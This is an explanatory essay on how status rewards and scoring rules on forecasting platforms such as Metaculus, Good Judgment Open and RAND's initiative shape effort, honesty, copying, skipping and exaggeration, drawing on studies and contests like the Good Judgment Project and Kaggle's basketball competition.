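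Moldovanu, Sela and Shi earlier studied contests for status, using one particular formula for the value of status. According to Immorlica and colleagues, the three proved that the finest possible ranking was best, and that a coarse ranking drew at least half as much effort under certain assumptions about ability. Immorlica and colleagues show that the fine ranking can fail badly if people value status by a different formula. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of status forecasters care about, and a site probably has users who care about each kind.

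People can also choose not to take part. *Incentives, gamification, and game theory* (Easley and Ghosh, 2016) compares badges for meeting a fixed standard with badges for being among the top contributors. If the fixed standard is too high, there is an equilibrium in which nobody takes part. A badge for a fixed number of top contributors always draws some effort, because a small effort would win it if nobody else took part. A badge for the top 1% of participants doesn't guarantee any effort, although this should matter little on a leaderboard with thousands of names.

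These models fit forecasting imperfectly because the designer in them wants more contributions, and a forecasting site could collect many careless ones. Immorlica and colleagues note that a designer could count only contributions above a certain quality. A question-and-answer site can judge an answer the same day, but a forecasting site has to wait for the question to resolve, and even then luck accounts for much of the score.

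### Badges on Stack Overflow and awards on Wikipedia

Badges change what people do. *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, by Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, used a complete record of actions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, from July 2008 to December 2010. It examined two badges. "Civic Duty" requires 300 votes on other people's posts, and "Electorate" requires 600 votes on questions, with at least one question vote for every four votes on answers. Users can see how many votes they still need.

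Among users who were active at least 60 days before and after winning each badge, voting rose substantially in the days before the win and then fell almost at once to near its old level. These users asked and answered questions at about the same rate throughout, so most of the extra voting added to their normal activity. Before winning the Electorate badge, they also switched some of their votes from answers to questions.

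Part of that peak could be an artefact, since people tend to cross any threshold on days when they vote a lot. In a more convincing test, Anderson and colleagues grouped users by how many votes of each kind they had cast and looked at what they did next. The share choosing to vote on a question rose as they approached 600 question votes and dropped just after. The badge is the only obvious reason for a change at 600.

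Anderson and colleagues' model suggests setting badges surprisingly far off, so that they motivate people for longer, and spacing several of them out. But a vote takes seconds, and the badge counts votes without checking whether they were careful. A badge for making 300 forecasts would probably bring in more forecasts, then a lull. However, *Game for Brainstorm* finds that badges on a knowledge-sharing site raised both the quantity and the quality of contributions, although a wide variety of badges discouraged users from sharing more.

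*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports a randomised experiment on symbolic rewards. Gallus worked with senior editors of the German-language Wikipedia to create an award for newcomers. Each month a script picked out around 3,000 people who had made their first edit and removed those who were blocked or had barely contributed. A manual check of the remaining 500 or so for vandals, advertisers and second accounts left about 370. Gallus chose 150 of them at random, posted an award on their personal pages and listed their pseudonyms on an official page. The experiment covered 4,007 people over 11 months.

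The award raised the share of newcomers who were still active the following month by 20%, and the share still contributing to articles by 13%. The winners remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. The award came with no money, and winners could not easily use it to get a job because nobody else knew who was behind the pseudonym.

A forecasting title differs from this award in two ways. The Wikipedia newcomers did not know there was anything to compete for, so Gallus measured how people respond to recognition they have already received, rather than how hard they work to get it. A leaderboard also shows nearly everyone on it that they did not win, which the experiment did not do, and the average gain among winners does not show the effect on the rest. Still, the result suggests that a pseudonymous honour can keep volunteers coming back, which forecasting sites need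 because a forecast goes out of date unless someone updates it.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project is the best-known attempt to get good forecasts from volunteers. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran it as one of several university teams in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes thousands of volunteers with an average age of forty. Of these, 83% were male, 74% were US citizens and more than half had postgraduate training. They were an unusual group, so a reward that appealed to them might not appeal to other people.

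The volunteers answered the agency's questions on geopolitics, and the project scored each volunteer and kept a leaderboard. Each year it named the top 2% superforecasters, and the next year it put them in teams with one another and gave them special forums. The project combined everyone's forecasts with an algorithm and pushed the result towards 0% or 100% before submitting it. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the project won every year by a wide margin. They credit five things: finding talented people, training them in probabilistic reasoning, putting forecasters in teams, putting the best ones in elite teams, and the algorithms.

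The superforecasters kept performing well after they received the title. People chosen for top scores were probably lucky as well as skilled, so the group's scores should have slipped towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports no such slip in two consecutive years, across hundreds of questions on a wide array of topics. Luck alone would not have lasted, so they must have had some skill from the start. But something also seems to have offset the expected slip, and the superforecasters had received several things at once that could have done so.

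The effect of training is the easiest to isolate, because the project ran a randomised test of a one-hour course. Teamwork is on the list of five, so the project's leaders thought it helped even outside the elite groups. Selection and status are much harder to separate. Superforecasters got a title, skilled teammates and a private place to discuss questions, all because of their scores, and the project did not randomly choose which top scorers got the title. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers calls choosing superforecasters and forming their teams "our best, strongest intervention", which treats the two as a single step.

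Comparing people just above the 2% line with people just below it would remove most of the difference in skill, but it would not isolate the effect of the title, because everyone above the line also joined an elite team. To measure that effect, a site would have to give titles at random to people with similar records, as Gallus did with awards, and keep everything else the same. The Good Judgment Project is therefore good evidence that volunteers can forecast well for years when status is one of several rewards, but weak evidence that status is the cause.

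Most people drawn by the project's fame did not stay. After a superforecaster described her hobby on American national radio, 20,000 volunteers signed up for the fourth year. Luckbox reports that many balked when they found out how much they had to learn to make accurate predictions, and that about 5,000 forecasters remained at the end. A title for the top 2% did not keep the others, as one would expect when most people have little chance of earning it. The volunteers who dropped out may also have been less committed, in which case their departure made the remaining crowd look better without anybody trying harder.

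### Paying people to state their beliefs

Economists have tested whether paying people in experiments under a proper rule gets better answers about their beliefs than simply asking. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) cite three earlier studies in which paid answers beat unpaid ones, and several in which proper rules beat improper ones. Their own experiment shows that a proper rule can also make answers worse.

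Experimenters told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, for example eight in ten, and asked them to state it, so an honest student only had to repeat the number. A student who stated $q$ had a chance of $1-(1-q)^2$ of winning $8 if the urn was red, and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. Each chance is one minus the Brier penalty. Since there was only one prize, honesty was best even for someone who dislikes risk, and the instructions said that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning.

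When the screen showed the chances of winning for each possible answer, 41.5% of the reports were false. When the researchers hid those numbers and kept everything else the same, 21.7% were false. In a third version, students began without the numbers and learnt them from the feedback after each round. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The students who saw the numbers mostly erred towards 50%. With a true chance of 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time and a report of 70% wins 83% of the time, a difference worth eight cents. But the false report raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, the less likely colour. One student explained that staying at 50–50 would win 75% of the time whichever urn the computer had picked. A calculator that showed the overall chance of winning reduced false reports, but 32.5%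 of reports were still false, so misunderstanding was probably only part of the cause.

The same flatness makes a proper score a weak reward for research. The penalty is too small to motivate an evening's reading or to stop people from hedging. The experiment may matter for forecasting sites that display the points at stake as users choose a probability, as Metaculus did under its old system, because users can see how many fewer points they would lose with a more cautious forecast if they are wrong.

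Other researchers dispute how general the result is. Healy and Kagel had people answer in teams, read the teams' chat messages, and found very little evidence of manipulation. False reports on easy questions were rare whether or not people saw the payment rule, and errors on hard questions came from confusion. Most people told the truth even under a rule that did not reward it. When Healy and Kagel repeated the original experiment, the results depended on the design of the screen. But Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed many such tests and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

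Few of these experiments measure effort. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, measured it under another common payment rule. Explaining that rule also increased false reports, but did not change how long people spent on the task. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared two paid methods with simply asking people online, and found that the paid methods took significantly more mental effort. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, simply asking gave answers that were at least as accurate.

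So unpaid people will often report a belief honestly when they already have one and have no incentive to distort it. Forecasting is harder because a good forecast often takes research. Participants in the urn experiment could not improve their guesses by reading for an hour, so these results provide little evidence about whether unpaid people would make that effort.

### Points for time spent

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the problem in 2022 with two imaginary forecasters. Susan researches each question for an hour and is always right. Randy enters a gut feeling in ten seconds and gets through 360 questions in the same hour. Metaculus then awarded points mostly for taking part, so a lazy answer could earn about 50 points on a question where a perfect one earned about 200. With an unlimited supply of questions, Randy would earn about 90 times as many points as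 Susan.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that the old points still favoured honesty. On a question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, a forecast of 60% earned 57 points whatever happened. Someone who believed the chance was 90% and said so would gain 136 points if Russia invaded and lose 215 if it didn't, for an expected gain of 101. The reader was right, but rewarding honesty is different from rewarding effort. An honest, informed answer earned an average of 44 points more than a thoughtless 60%, while a forecaster could earn 57 by spending ten seconds on another question.

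An employee of Metaculus replied that its tournaments used different scoring, and that anyone near the top of a tournament had outperformed other forecasters. Metaculus has since replaced the old points for its other questions too. Alexander conceded that the system somehow worked, since many people on the leaderboard were excellent forecasters. He guessed that nobody cared enough to copy Randy. If so, the points worked only while people did not want them very much.

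Play money has no Randy problem, since a trader profits only by beating other traders. But it discourages research in another way, because people must choose where to put a limited balance. A Manifold market once put the wrestler Dwayne Johnson's chance of becoming president at 9%. Alexander worked out that betting a whole starting balance of 1,000 against him would push the price down to 2% and earn 35 units after two and a half years. He suggested a small interest-free loan for each market, which users could spend only there. Manifold's staff liked the idea but worried that people would use fake accounts to create money.

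Alexander thought points earned no reputation partly because everybody knew that they mixed skill with gaming and hours spent. His exception was the superforecaster title, which does impress the few people who have heard of it. Unlike with points, nobody could earn the title by spending ten seconds on each question and answering more of them than everyone else. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten compared forecasting to competitive programming, where most people stay just long enough to show off and get hired. If forecasters behave that way, a valuable title may lead them to work hard until they earn it and do little afterward, as happens with Stack Overflow badges.

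Some people will forecast without any reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that many Metaculus users have made forecasts about events in 2100 and beyond, though they can hardly expect money or admiration for them.

### Having a rank to lose

Forecasters also worry that a valuable reputation would make people timid. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.15 over 200 questions might want to learn about a new subject and expect to score 0.30 on the first 20 questions. Answering them would worsen the average to 0.164. The forecaster would learn something and the crowd might benefit from the forecasts, but a stranger comparing records would see only the decline. The safest way to protect the average is to stay with familiar topics or stop forecasting.

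People near the bottom of a public ranking have a reason to leave, because every new forecast shows publicly that they are worse than others. They can still be useful to the crowd, and they have the most to gain from practice. People competing for rank also have less reason to share what they find. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, a badge loses value whenever another user earns it, so a forecaster who posts a good source in the comments can lower the value of their own badge by helping others earn it.

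There is little evidence on how much this matters. The Wikipedia award provides none, because newcomers had no rank to protect. The superforecasters' steady accuracy suggests that a title need not make people worse at forecasting, but it doesn't show whether they avoided unfamiliar subjects. Working in elite teams may have made them more willing to share, because forecasters have more reason to explain a good idea to teammates than to rivals.

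## How point systems reward skipping, copying and staying silent

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on one question at a time, but a reputation is a single number that combines a user's scores on hundreds of questions. The way a site combines those scores can undo the incentive to be honest. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, looked for this problem on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a site run from Georgetown University. Most of their results concern people who want as many points as possible, regardless of their rank.

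The platforms have changed since then. CSET-Foretell became INFER and later the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed. RAND keeps the initiative's final standings in a read-only archive. The table gives each platform's latest published rules. "Coverage" is the share of a question's lifetime during which a user had an active forecast.

| Ranking | How it combines scores | Skipping a question |
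|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Baseline medals | Sum of Baseline scores, where 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100 | Adds 0 |
| Metaculus Peer medals | Sum of Peer scores divided by total coverage, or by 30 if coverage is lower | Leaves a long record unchanged |
| Metaculus tournaments since March 2024 | Sum of Peer scores, which the site then squares to share out prizes | Adds 0 |
| Good Judgment Open profiles | Average Brier score | Leaves the average unchanged |
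| Good Judgment Open challenges | Sum of Brier scores relative to the crowd's median score | Adds 0 |
| RAND, until it closed | Sum of relative Brier scores | Added 0 |

### Averages reward skipping

A forecaster who knows that an event has probability $q$, and says so, expects a Brier score of $q(1-q)$. That is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.16 for a 20% or 80% chance, and 0.09 for a 10% or 90% chance. Someone whose average Brier score is 0.16 should therefore expect a worse score than that on any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. Sempere and Lawsen conclude that a forecaster who cares about the average should skip these questions.

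Some honest forecasts are certain to worsen a forecaster's average score. If the same person, whose average is 0.16, says 45%, the best score they can get is 0.45², or about 0.20, when the event doesn't happen. Since 0.4² is 0.16, any forecast between 40% and 60% will worsen their average whatever the outcome. They can therefore protect their average by skipping the most uncertain questions, where the public may most want a good forecast.

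Good Judgment Open still shows this average in large type on each user's profile. The site averages a question's score only over the days when the user had a forecast standing, so a user can also skip the early days, when less is known. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the example of two people who get the same Brier score for putting 75% on an event that then happens, although one did so a day earlier.

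The site's leaderboards use the relative score instead, which subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from the user's. A developer at Cultivate Labs, the company that built both Good Judgment Open and the RAND platform, defended this in reply to Sempere, who had helped write an online version of the argument. The developer said that users gain wherever they can improve on the crowd, which is the site's aim, and that skipping a question gives them the median score. In the developer's experience, getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem than which questions they chose.

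Sempere's answer was that small corrections can matter too. One question was whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. The crowd put the chance at 3%, so someone who was sure it would not fail could beat the crowd by only 0.0018 on Good Judgment Open's scale. Good forecasters typically beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so on a site that averages relative scores, this answer would lower a good forecaster's average. On a site that adds them up, it would raise the total, but by almost nothing. Sempere had experimented with a larger multiplier for important questions, though organisers then have to decide which those are.

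Metaculus does use an average for its Peer medals. In a note on the design, it reports that its staff first tested simpler versions. When they ranked users by average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When they required 30 questions, all the winners had answered between 30 and 40, probably because luck affects the average most in records that only just qualify. They solved this by adding imaginary questions with a score of zero to short records. The minimum coverage of 30 now has the same effect.

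On Metaculus, a user with coverage below 30 can raise their average Peer score by forecasting on any question where they expect a positive score. Above 30, only questions where they expect to beat their current average will raise it, so the best forecasters have the most reason to skip questions. Metaculus acknowledged that its averages might discourage strategic users from taking part. It suggested letting users exclude a question from their average before they first forecast on it, but the current medal rules don't include this option.

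The 2024 change to the Peer medals fixed a related fault, in which joining a question late could lower a good forecaster's average. Metaculus counts a user's score as zero for the time before their first forecast. Suppose a user with an average of +20 over 40 questions joined another one halfway through and did equally well from then on. They got +10 for that question, which lowered their average to 19.8 under the old rule. The new rule divides by coverage, which keeps the average at 20. However, users can now wait to see other people's forecasts without lowering their average.

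### Totals reward copying

Adding up scores removes the reason to avoid hard questions, but it can also reward people for answering questions they know nothing about. Metaculus' old points mostly rewarded participation, which favoured Randy and his ten-second guesses. Instead of guessing, he could have entered the community forecast, which combines the forecasts of all the site's users. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, judged that someone who did this on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also checked track records and found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community forecast.

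They also proved that a score comparing each user with the average of everyone else's scores rewards copying. Let the other forecasts have mean $m$ and variance $V$. If the event happens, the other users' average Brier score is $(1-m)^2+V$, and if it doesn't, it is $m^2+V$. A user who copies the others by entering $m$ scores $(1-m)^2$ or $m^2$, and so beats the average by $V$ either way. For example, if five people say 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the variance is 0.02. A copier who enters 40% is sure to gain 0.02, twice the 0.01 gained from an evening's reading in the earlier example.

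The proof does not apply to Good Judgment Open. Schuler and colleagues had already published Cultivate Labs' formula, which compares users with the median score instead of the average. On a yes-or-no question, copying the median forecast earns the median score and therefore gains nothing, as the developer said. Copying the site's graph could still earn a small gain after important news, because the graph shows the mean of only the most recent 40% of forecasts, while the scoring baseline includes old forecasts that users have not updated. Nobody seems to have measured this gain.

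Metaculus found that scoring forecasts against the median does not stop copying if the payout formula rewards a score of zero. Its tournaments in 2021 scored forecasts against the community median on a logarithmic scale. Each forecaster's share of the prizes was proportional to their coverage times the exponential of their total score. Most people did worse than the median and had negative totals. A bot that always copied the median would have scored exactly zero, and Metaculus (2022) calculated that it would have come first in the Trade Signal Tournament, with about 15% of the prize pool. By the same formula, ten copies of the bot would have taken about 64%, assuming everybody else's scores stayed the same.

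Metaculus responded by hiding the community forecast at the start of each question and, in its tournaments up to then, counting coverage only during this hidden period. The simple bot would then win nothing, but a cleverer one could enter 50% until the median appeared and then copy it. Using data from two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that such a bot would finish in the bottom half if the site hid the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration. Hiding the median also deprives readers of the crowd's forecast during that time. Metaculus said it could hide the median permanently if it only wanted to reward accuracy, but it also wanted to give the public good forecasts.

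The later switch to Peer scores reopened part of the gap. Metaculus made the change because most users had negative scores against the median and found this demoralising, whereas Peer scores always average zero. It credited Sempere with first suggesting the idea. But Peer scores are the kind of score that Sempere and Lawsen's proof covers, except that they use logarithms instead of squares. In the example with five forecasters, a copier who enters 40% gets a Peer score of +7.0 if the event happens and +2.9 if it doesn't. Metaculus explains that the community forecast earns a positive Peer score because it is better than most of the individual forecasts in it.

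Two features of the current rules limit what copiers can win. The total is squared, so a copier with half the points of a leading forecaster gets a quarter of that forecaster's prize. Copiers also score zero until the hidden period ends, though when Metaculus introduced Peer scores that period lasted only two or three days by default, far less than 20% of the time that a months-long question is open. Metaculus has also defined a "spot" score, which normally counts only the forecast standing when the community forecast appears. This makes copying useless, but it doesn't reward later updates.

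How much harm copying does is uncertain. Sempere and Lawsen thought people lazy enough to copy would rarely update, so the copiers' old forecasts would slow the community forecast's response to news. They also thought newcomers who started from the median and adjusted it a little might improve it, and would get a lot of practice. They did not measure either effect.

### When early resolution counts as full participation

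Many questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline, and close early if it does. Good Judgment Open averages a user's daily scores and multiplies the result by their participation rate, the share of possible days on which they had an active forecast. If a question closes early, the days after it closes don't count as possible days.

Sempere and Lawsen's example is a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving no after a year. A forecaster states $p$ for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0%. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life, and the penalty of $(1-p)^2$ counts in full. Otherwise they are only 2 weeks out of 52, and the penalty of $p^2$ counts for 1/26 of its value. The expected score is

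$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$p=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\cdot\frac{2}{52}}\approx 0.74.$$

Someone who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. This lowers the score from 0.081, for an honest report, to 0.026, a drop of more than two thirds. Subtracting the crowd's score does not change which report is best, because the forecaster cannot affect the crowd's score.

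The distortion grows as the early window gets shorter. Sempere and Lawsen describe a two-year question with a 1% chance of resolving yes on the first day, and say that the best report is 99.86%. They mistakenly put 1 instead of 0.01 into their formula, and the correct answer is about 88%. Their broader claim still holds, because the best report approaches 100% as the window shrinks.

Fixing each day's weight in advance solves this problem. In the example, the two weeks would count for 2/52 whichever way the question resolved, and the best report would be 10% again. Metaculus does this by giving everyone a score of zero for the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close. It calls this "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen call the same thing not truncating the participation rate. The drawback is that a forecaster who was right about an event in the first week of a year-long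 question gets only about a fiftieth of the points. This surprised enough new users that Metaculus added an explanation to its FAQ.

The same fault can return when a site groups questions by year. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving yes this week and otherwise resolving no at the end of the five years. An optimist who says 99% on all of them will look very accurate next week, when only the questions that resolved yes have been scored. Metaculus therefore keeps each question in the medal period it started in, even if it closes early, so users may have to wait years for the points.

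Good Judgment replied to Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. The company said it had raised the matter with IARPA during the Good Judgment Project, but other tournament participants had voted against fixing the score. It also said that its private platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule. But the public site's rules, last updated in June 2024, still multiply by the participation rate and mention no correction for early resolution. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* described no correction either, so the fault may well affect the final standings in RAND's archive.

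Forecasters can provably exploit the flaw, but the evidence that they do is weaker. Sempere and Lawsen point to one question on Good Judgment Open, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. They judged the crowd's early probabilities to be far too high, as the flaw would encourage. However, they did not think people had inflated them deliberately, and forecasters can overestimate the chance of a resignation for other reasons.

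They also quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell on a question about an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. The forecaster wrote that a yes would bring a lot of points, while a no could only come years later, when those points would no longer matter to them. Fixing the weights does not solve this, because a proper rule works only if people care about points whenever they arrive.

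The flaw can also reward pushing a crowd's forecast towards 0% or 100%. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening at the halfway point and cannot happen later. Under the participation-rate rule, where lower scores are better, reporting 60% for the first half has an expected score of 0.168, and reporting 75% improves it to 0.150. If both outcomes counted in full, the honest report of 60% would do better, scoring 0.24 against 0.26. The Good Judgment Project pushed its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100% in this way, so some of its success in IARPA's tournament may have come from the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small. Even an unfair advantage of 10% to 20% would not have changed the winner, since the project reported being 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

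Schuler and colleagues objected to a different effect of the time-weighting. In their example, two people who both give 25% to an event that happens get relative scores of +0.5 and +0.25, and the worse score goes to the one who forecast a day earlier, when less was known, so a weak forecaster scores better by starting late. Their alternative gives the worst possible score for every missing day and counts later errors more heavily. But it still divides by the number of days the question was actually open, so it keeps the early-resolution fault. In the example of the 10% event, it makes the distortion worse, because the first two weeks of a full year count for even less, and the best report rises from 74% to about 93%.

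### Keeping evidence private

Relative scores, like ranks, discourage people from sharing what they find. Sempere and Lawsen found that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments. On Metaculus, the top ten forecasters had commented on a median of 9% of the questions they answered, with individual rates from 0.7% to 60%. One top-ten forecaster said they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because they realised that sharing hurt them.

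That admission is the best evidence that incentives cause some of the silence. The percentages alone can't show this, because writing takes time and most people on most websites don't comment. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a user's account of Good Judgment Open, reports that the user's rank in the site's challenges ranged from the top 0.1% to around the 60th percentile. The rank depended partly on answering every question as soon as it opened, which takes diligence more than judgement.

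The RAND platform's record suggests that the scoring rule is not the main obstacle to getting explanations. The platform ranked people by the same kind of relative score as Good Judgment Open and used software from the same company, but it asked for a rationale with every forecast. Its users wrote 183,752 rationales for 200,901 forecasts, a rate of 91%. A forecaster can still write a rationale that leaves out the most important fact. RAND also had to tell users not to paste text from AI tools as their own analysis, which suggests that some of them treated the rationale as a chore.

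Good Judgment Open shows each user's probabilities, so rivals can learn something even from a forecaster who writes nothing. If someone with a good record suddenly forecasts 100%, they probably know something. The Cultivate Labs developer argued that this visibility also limits deception, since a forecaster cannot publish a misleading argument and hide a forecast that contradicts it.

Deliberate deception has happened where money was at stake. Sempere and Lawsen cite a poll by an outfit called Delphi Analytica, which put the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. After it appeared, the price of a Stabenow win on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing the day at 70. An elections expert thought the main motive was probably trolling. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider false information an urgent problem on forecasting sites, but thought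 it might become one if prizes or audiences grew.

Platforms now reward comments separately. Metaculus awards medals by h-index, so a user with ten comments that each have at least ten upvotes scores 10. This discourages users from posting many weak comments or relying on a single popular one. The Metaculus Cup, a tournament series, has also paid cash prizes for comments, though a commenter can win no more once their total reaches $750. Good Judgment Open says that becoming a superforecaster takes good comments and collegiality as well as elite accuracy. These rewards depend on readers' opinions, and readers may upvote a persuasive comment that turns out to be wrong. If upvotes are worth money, rivals also have a reason to withhold them.

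Sempere and Lawsen proposed a score that combines the forecaster's own accuracy with the accuracy of the crowd, so that forecasters gain by sharing evidence. It works only if the organiser pays out the score directly. If the score decides how forecasters divide a fixed prize, each again gains from the others' mistakes. But with direct payment the organiser cannot know in advance how much the tournament will cost, which funders dislike. A site that rewards users only with reputation has a problem similar to that of a fixed prize, because any ranking makes users compete with each other again.

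### Fake accounts

In a Sybil attack, one participant acts through many accounts. Sempere and Lawsen describe how a forecaster could use puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, which would make her look better by comparison. They report no case of this.

How well the attack works depends on the baseline. Suppose ten people say 20%, she says 10%, and the event does not happen. Her Peer score is +11.8. If she adds one puppet that says 90%, her score rises to +30.7. The puppet also raises the other ten from −1.2 to +17.8 each, so her lead over them barely changes. She does gain on everyone who skipped the question, so the attack works best on questions that few of her rivals have answered. If the baseline is the median, as on Good Judgment Open, one puppet changes nothing in this example, and she would need about as many puppets as there are real forecasters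 for the attack to work.

Puppet accounts can also copy forecasts. The ten copying bots that Metaculus worried about in 2022 could have belonged to one person as easily as to ten friends. Squaring the total doesn't prevent this, because each account collects its own share of the prize. A median baseline protects against sabotage by puppets and gives copiers nothing on a yes-or-no question, but it left most Metaculus users with negative scores. Peer scores penalize ordinary users less, but a site that adopts them has to rely more on finding and banning duplicate accounts.

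## How competing for first place distorts probabilities, and ranking rules that prevent it

A forecaster who wants to finish first has a reason to distort probabilities even under a proper scoring rule, because the forecast with the best expected score is often not the one most likely to beat every rival. Medals, or a title for the top 2%, create a weaker form of the same incentive.

### How an honest forecaster loses

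Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two people forecast one event and the better Brier score wins. Ruth believes the event has an 80% chance and Omar believes 90%. If both report what they believe, Ruth wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90% instead, she wins whenever the event happens. Reporting 95% would therefore raise her chance of winning, by her own estimate, from 20% to 80%, although it would worsen her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825.

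Omar can do the same. If he expects Ruth to say 95%, he will want to say 97%, and then she has a reason to go higher still. If a coin toss settles ties, they stop only when both say 100%. Neither then gains by going lower, because a lower number wins only if the event doesn't happen, while a tie gives each of them a 50% chance of winning. The organiser can't learn from these reports whether the chance was nearer 80% or 90%.

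When three forecasters compete for first place, the best one may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses even though her forecast is exactly right. By reporting 0% or 100%, she would raise her chance of winning from zero to 50%.

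The distortion is not always towards an extreme. In another of Witkowski and colleagues' examples, three people forecast a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest forecast wins. If they all report the average, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them instead reports slightly less than 0.5, that person wins whenever the number falls below their report, which is almost half the time.

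Few people care only about winning, though. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who are each paid by a proper scoring rule, plus a bonus for doing better than the other. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the bonus can be an explicit prize or something implicit, and forecasters who care about their relative rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

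Even a small bonus for winning can be enough to make Ruth exaggerate. Moving her forecast from 80% to just above 90% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.01 and raises her chance of winning by 60 percentage points, so she gains if she values winning more than an improvement of about 0.017 in the score. In the earlier example, an evening's reading improved the expected score by 0.01, so she will exaggerate if she values winning as much as two such evenings' progress.

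### Kaggle's basketball contest

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-analysis competitions, runs an annual contest on the American college basketball tournament. Entrants give a win probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

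Landgraf described his method in an interview with Kaggle, part of which appears in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017). He built a model of the games and a second model, trained on entries from 2015, of what his rivals would submit. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times and looked for the submission that most often finished in the top five, which won prizes. He estimated that the submission he chose had a 25% chance of finishing there, compared with 15% for his honest forecast.

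Those two figures overstate what distortion alone achieved. The 25% was for a pair of entries, which the rules allowed, while the 15% seems to be for a single one. But a second entry helps only if it differs from the first, so allowing two already encourages submitting something other than one's best estimate. Landgraf's honest forecast was also far better than average, since a randomly chosen entrant had about a 1% chance of a top-five place. He told Battelle that luck plays a big role and that the goal is to maximise it. The next year, when only the top three won prizes, he put his own chance of winning one at about 4%.

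Other entrants had noticed the same incentive. In a talk about the 2015 contest, Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341, advised people to "gamble more" by adjusting the predictions for a few games by hand, and said that most of the top and bottom teams had done this. Exaggeration should produce this pattern, since it moves people out of the middle of the ranking in both directions.

The contest has since grown to 3,485 entries (LaRock, 2026, *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*). A larger field makes gambling more tempting, because the winner has to beat more rivals, including the luckiest. It also gives entrants more reason to study their rivals. Witkowski and colleagues count this as a separate drawback for the organiser, because time spent predicting what other people will submit is not spent predicting the games.

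### How much a perfect forecaster gains by distorting

Landgraf could not know the true probabilities, so nobody can say exactly how far he departed from them. Sempere and Lawsen avoided this problem by simulating a forecaster who knows the true distribution of every answer. She competes against 30 less accurate rivals on five questions with numerical answers and wants to finish in the top three.

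On five questions, a forecaster with perfect knowledge who reports honestly succeeds 13.5% of the time. A randomly chosen contestant succeeds 9.7% of the time, less than four percentage points behind. Distorting her forecast on one question raises the informed forecaster's chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raises it to 17.3%. Sempere and Lawsen ran 5,000 simulated tournaments for each setting, so luck shifts each figure by about half a point. Picking the best of many settings also inflates the result a little, but probably cannot explain a gain of nearly four points.

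They also simulated a contest of ten yes-or-no questions with four kinds of forecaster. The first group was skilled and honest. The second was equally skilled but slightly exaggerated every forecast. The third was just as skilled but changed only the forecast closest to 50%, moving it at random to 0% or 100%. The fourth was unskilled. Those who gambled on a single question reached the top places most often, followed by unskilled forecasters who got lucky and then by those who exaggerated every forecast. The skilled, honest forecasters reached the top places least often.

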